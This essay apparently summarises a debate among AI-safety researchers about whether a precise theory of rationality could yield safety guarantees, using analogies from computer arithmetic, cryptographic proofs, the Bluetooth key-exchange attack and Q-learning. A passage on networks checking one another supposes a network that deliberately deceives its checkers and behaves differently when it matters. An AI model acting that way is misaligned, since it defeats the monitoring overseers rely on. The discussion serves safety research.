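This is a fair reply, although levels are hard to count. Ideas about liberty led to a constitution, the constitution to courts, and the courts to detailed rules about when police may search a house, which someone could count as three levels. If Shah counted every success as one level, no example could refute his first premise. His test partly prevents this. By that test, the search rules are still close to the theory, because one can justify them by talking about liberty.

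Demski doubted that precision decides how useful a theory is. Astronomy is very precise and has few industrial uses, while most of biology is as messy as fitness and has transformed medicine. He thought it mattered more whether a theory was about the kind of thing people wanted to build. Shah conceded that an imprecise theory can help when people have to get everything right the first time. Doctors would probably have learned to ration antibiotics without the theory of evolution, he said, but later and after more deaths. This didn't convince him that MIRI had chosen the right research.

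### Knowing the size of the error

Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that can support two or more levels. This makes Shah's first premise true by definition, so his argument depends entirely on the other two. The definition first appeared in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), the essay that their paper grew out of. Manheim disagreed with the definition at the time, arguing that every step up a level loses some accuracy and that a theory is precise if people can work out how much.

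Computer arithmetic fits Manheim's account well. In the usual format for decimals, a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004. But rounding makes each addition wrong by at most about one part in nine quadrillion, so the total of a million positive numbers is wrong by at most about one part in nine billion. Engineers can use this arithmetic to design a bridge because they know how large its errors can be. Manheim thought economists were in a similar position when they assumed perfectly rational buyers and sellers, which they know is unrealistic. Psychologists describe people more accurately, but he thought nobody could tell how the remaining errors would add up in a whole market.

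Filan made the same point with transistors. Some of the transistors in a computer can fail without stopping it, because designers allow for failures at the levels above. Suppose a circuit gives a wrong answer once in 100 times. A designer can run three copies and take the majority's answer, which is wrong only if at least two copies fail together. With p = 0.01, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298,

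or about one in 3,400. John von Neumann worked out in the 1950s how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts in this way.

The calculation requires a known failure rate and independent failures. If half of all failures have a cause that affects all three copies, such as a power cut, the majority is still wrong at least one time in 200. Filan applied the same reasoning to markets, where a model of rational traders can work well if people's mistakes are unrelated. In a bubble, many people make the same mistake and the model fails.

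Shah accepted that known margins of error would make it easier to add levels, but said he would be surprised if a theory of rationality had margins narrow enough to be useful. He noted that guarantees about how neural networks generalise were seldom tight. Some of these guarantees have since improved, but they still assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. So far they support his premise that the theories will stay imprecise, but they don't prove it.

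Applying a theory usually relies on lower levels of abstraction. A logical inductor, for example, has to be implemented as a program, which relies on arithmetic and hardware. Filan thought these lower levels were mostly unproblematic, except for machine learning, which often lacks good theory. Shah agreed that machine learning was the only one he worried about. *Something like realism about rationality* suggests adding a fourth premise to Shah's argument, that even a precise theory would be hard to apply to AI systems built without it.

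### Arguments with few assumptions

Demski thought one could be confident in a system without a theory that predicts its behaviour accurately. In computer security, he said, a good argument relies on a few assumptions, each of them very likely, and a defence is weaker if it needs an exact model of the attackers. For example, a bank can keep a copy of its records on an offline disk in a vault. The bank then only has to assume that hackers can't reach the disk, so it doesn't have to guess what they will try.

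Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If that system is a level or more above an imprecise theory, it's hard even to state the right assumptions, and nearly impossible to be very confident in them.

This problem also arises in a much simpler system, Bluetooth, the standard for short-range wireless connections. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes how two devices agree on a secret key. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates x and y. Each then combines the point it received with its own secret number, and both arrive at the same key. To detect tampering, both devices display a six-digit number that depends on the two x-coordinates, and the owner checks that the numbers match.

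In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this method was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it. An attacker between the devices could change both y-coordinates to zero, and the six-digit numbers would still match because they didn't depend on y. A quarter of the time, both devices then computed a key of zero, which the attacker also knew. Lindell's proof didn't rule out this attack because it covered a version in which the six-digit numbers depended on both coordinates. In that version, the owner would have missed the change only about once in a million times.

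This supports Shah, because cryptographers made the mistake even with a method that fits on a page. They could at least find the gap by checking the proof against the published standard, but nobody has a comparable description of how a large neural network makes its decisions.

### Birds and cars

Ngo doubted that a general theory of intelligence would be much use to engineers, since a theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird. In one sense it does. Poultry breeders use an equation from the mathematical theory of selection,

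R = h²S,

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is the expected improvement in their chicks. If the parents are 200 grams heavier than average and h² is 0.4, their chicks should grow up 80 grams heavier than the previous generation. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues reported raising several breeds on the same feed. At eight weeks, a commercial breed from 2005 weighed 4.2 kilograms, and one that breeders had not selected since 1957 weighed 0.9.

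Ngo could answer, as Shah pointed out, that people bred animals successfully for thousands of years before anyone understood evolution. Fast-growing chickens also tend to have bad legs and weak hearts. The equation for weight doesn't predict these problems, so someone who wanted to prevent them would have to study chickens.

Kosoy called birds a confusing example, because a breeder modifies an existing creature that is already messy. Making something like a bird from scratch might require a theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves. She preferred to compare AI with cars. Car designers rely on mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics. They would do much worse by trial and error, especially at avoiding explosions too rare to show up in testing.

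A calculation illustrates her point about testing. If one journey in a million ends in an explosion, a manufacturer that runs a million test journeys still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no explosion. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about three million journeys. An engineer who knows how petrol burns and how much pressure a tank can bear may be able to rule out the explosion without running any test journeys.

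The comparison assumes that a theory of intelligence would, like mechanics, predict what particular parts will do. Ngo expected only general statements, such as that agents do worse when other agents oppose them. A car designer with only statements that general would still have to run many crash tests. Kosoy's other example, cryptography, is more helpful because people once had good reason to be just as pessimistic about it.

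### How a cipher came to have guarantees

People used secret codes for thousands of years with almost no theory. Kosoy imagined having the same argument with Ngo about cryptography in the 1960s. By then Claude Shannon had published a mathematical theory of secrecy, but it ignored how much computing an attacker would need. Ngo might have said that cryptography was obviously messy and that theorising about it was nearly useless. Cryptographers now justify many different methods with a theory that rests on a few conjectures about which problems are hard.

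An argument called a reduction links a method to a conjecture. *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004) explains the first reduction in public-key cryptography, for a method Michael Rabin published in 1979. Alice chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n. To send her a number m, someone squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder.

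If the primes are 7 and 11, for example, n is 77. The message 10 becomes 23, because 10² is 100 and 100 − 77 = 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Alice can find all four because she knows the primes, and she picks the one that makes sense as a message.

Now suppose an attacker has a program that can find one of these four numbers without knowing the primes. Anyone with the program could use it to discover the primes, as follows:

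1. Choose a number at random, such as 10, and work out its remainder, 23.
2. Give the program 23. It has no way of knowing which of the four numbers produced it.
3. If it returns 32, subtract 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the primes. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which gives 7.
4. If it returns 10 or 67, the result is no help, so start again with another number.

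Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance that ten in a row all fail is 1 in 1,024. A program that breaks Rabin's method could therefore be used to find the prime factors of n quickly. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but mathematicians have searched for a long time without finding a fast method that works on ordinary computers.

The guarantee applies only to attackers who must work from the message alone. The feature that makes the method provably secure against them also makes it useless against an attacker who can trick Alice into decoding numbers of his choice. As Ronald Rivest soon noticed, Alice would then be doing the program's job in the procedure above, and the attacker could work out her primes.

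### Whether intelligence allows similar guarantees

According to Koblitz and Menezes, a security proof needs an exact description of the method, a definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as success, explicit assumptions, and the proof itself. Researchers have trouble with each of these for advanced AI. They can list a network's weights but can't briefly describe what it does. They have not agreed on a definition of safe behaviour, though Kosoy thought such a definition would be valuable in itself. And they know of no problem, like factoring in cryptography, whose difficulty would guarantee that a system was safe.

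Richens and colleagues' proof that competent agents contain a world model works much like a cryptographic reduction, with the agent in place of the attacker's program. Logical induction resembles a cryptographic definition, since it requires a reasoner to withstand every fast trader. Both show that one can prove things about minds without knowing how they work inside, but neither guarantees that an agent will pursue the goals its makers intended.

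Cryptographers also leave part of their subject to craft. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* distinguishes the basic ingredients of cryptography, such as the cipher DES, from the protocols that people build with them. Designing a good ingredient is more an art than a science, but protocol design can become a science if one assumes that the ingredients are good. This separation makes failures easier to repair. By the late 1990s a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in a few days, but engineers could replace DES with a stronger cipher in many of the same protocols.

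AI researchers might similarly treat trained networks as components and prove results about systems that combine several. For example, three networks could check one another's work, like the three circuits. This would help much only if the networks failed independently, and networks with similar training may well make the same mistakes. Researchers could measure how often their mistakes coincide on ordinary tasks, but a network that deliberately deceived its checkers might behave differently when it mattered.

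### Predicting a strong optimiser

Demski wanted a theory that could roughly predict what an agent would do before anyone built it. Kosoy thought exact predictions were unattainable because a program that accurately predicts an agent is itself a version of that agent.

Another commenter called this "manifestly false". Programmers can often tell that a program will run for ever without running it. They can also work out what a program for the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, will do. The simplest such program calls itself tens of billions of times to find the fiftieth number, but someone with a pencil can get the answer, 12,586,269,025, with 48 additions.

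Kosoy agreed that one can predict some properties of a program this way. Her claim was about optimisers, which use computing power to find good solutions. If a prediction is close enough to the optimiser's answer to work just as well, the predictor must have solved the problem too. It can do this with a similar method and similar computing power, with a worse method and more power, or with a better method and less. The Fibonacci example fits the last case, because the pencil method is far more efficient than the program. She made an exception for easy problems and admitted that she didn't yet know the right way to formalise the claim.

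A theory of intelligence could plausibly be useful without predicting everything an agent does. Someone who could predict every move of the best chess program could play just as well by making those moves herself, but even a beginner can predict that the program will beat him and which squares its bishops can never reach. For the same reason, Kosoy thinks a theory of intelligence should describe general properties of agents. She compares it with computational complexity theory, which doesn't give programmers the best way to solve a problem but can show that only small or special cases are feasible.

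Even general properties can be impossible to establish for every program. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Kosoy concluded that a theory for analysing arbitrary AI systems was too ambitious, and that engineers would have to restrict their designs. Restricting designs has worked for some ordinary software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The team had written its roughly 8,700 lines of code with the proof in mind, and the proof took about 200,000 lines.

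Wentworth nevertheless wants a theory that applies to whatever agent someone builds. He compares it with statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but in practice lets physicists predict things they could never calculate particle by particle. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a theory, because it concerns procedures that are right about every program. A theory that was roughly right about the agents people are likely to build could still be very useful.

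### What each side would accept

Kosoy described three results she would consider worthwhile. The best would be an exact definition of an AI that does what its users want, with a practical algorithm and either a proof that it meets the definition or evidence as strong as cryptographers rely on. Failing that, she would accept a proof for an impractical algorithm and informal reasons to think a practical one behaves similarly. The least ambitious result would be a rigorous model of every way a system could fail, with informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

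Her model for the middle option is Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every action it corrects the entry Q:

new Q = Q + α(r + γM − Q).

Here r is the reward, M is the highest entry for the next situation, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. If Q is 5, r is 2, M is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new entry is 5 + 0.1 × (2 + 9 − 5) = 5.6. In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the table becomes correct in the long run if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and reduces its corrections at a suitable rate. DeepMind later replaced the table with a neural network, which learned to play many video games but had no such guarantee.

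An algorithm can resemble a proven method without sharing its guarantees. In 1995 Leemon Baird gave a simple example in which the estimates grow without limit once a formula with a few adjustable numbers replaces the table. Anyone relying on the middle option would therefore need evidence that the practical algorithm keeps the properties the proof depends on.

Shah was more optimistic about all three options than about MIRI's research, because they concern the AI systems people will eventually build. He would also accept an imprecise theory if it was only one step away from those systems. His example was researchers correcting the mistaken idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. Kosoy answered that some of MIRI's questions, such as how an agent can reason about itself, were relevant to her own programme. So the two still disagree about how indirect MIRI's research is.

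Demski doubts that a true theory of rationality exists and would settle for less. He studies agents because he finds them confusing, and riceissa quotes him as saying that AI safety work seems "fairly hopeless" while researchers remain so confused. In 2020 Ngo also welcomed attempts to reduce confusion and expected them to produce an imprecise theory, but he wanted researchers to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he now draws on economics and politics too, so he would probably be more interested in Filan's examples of companies and governments.

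The critic in the discussion of *Agent Foundations* would accept a mathematical theory if it came with an explanation of where it applies. A proof that a program's running time grows slowly with the size of its input is no help if the program still takes a thousand years on the smallest input anyone cares about. The critic values complexity theory because it also helps people recognise such cases, and wants a theory of agents to do the same.
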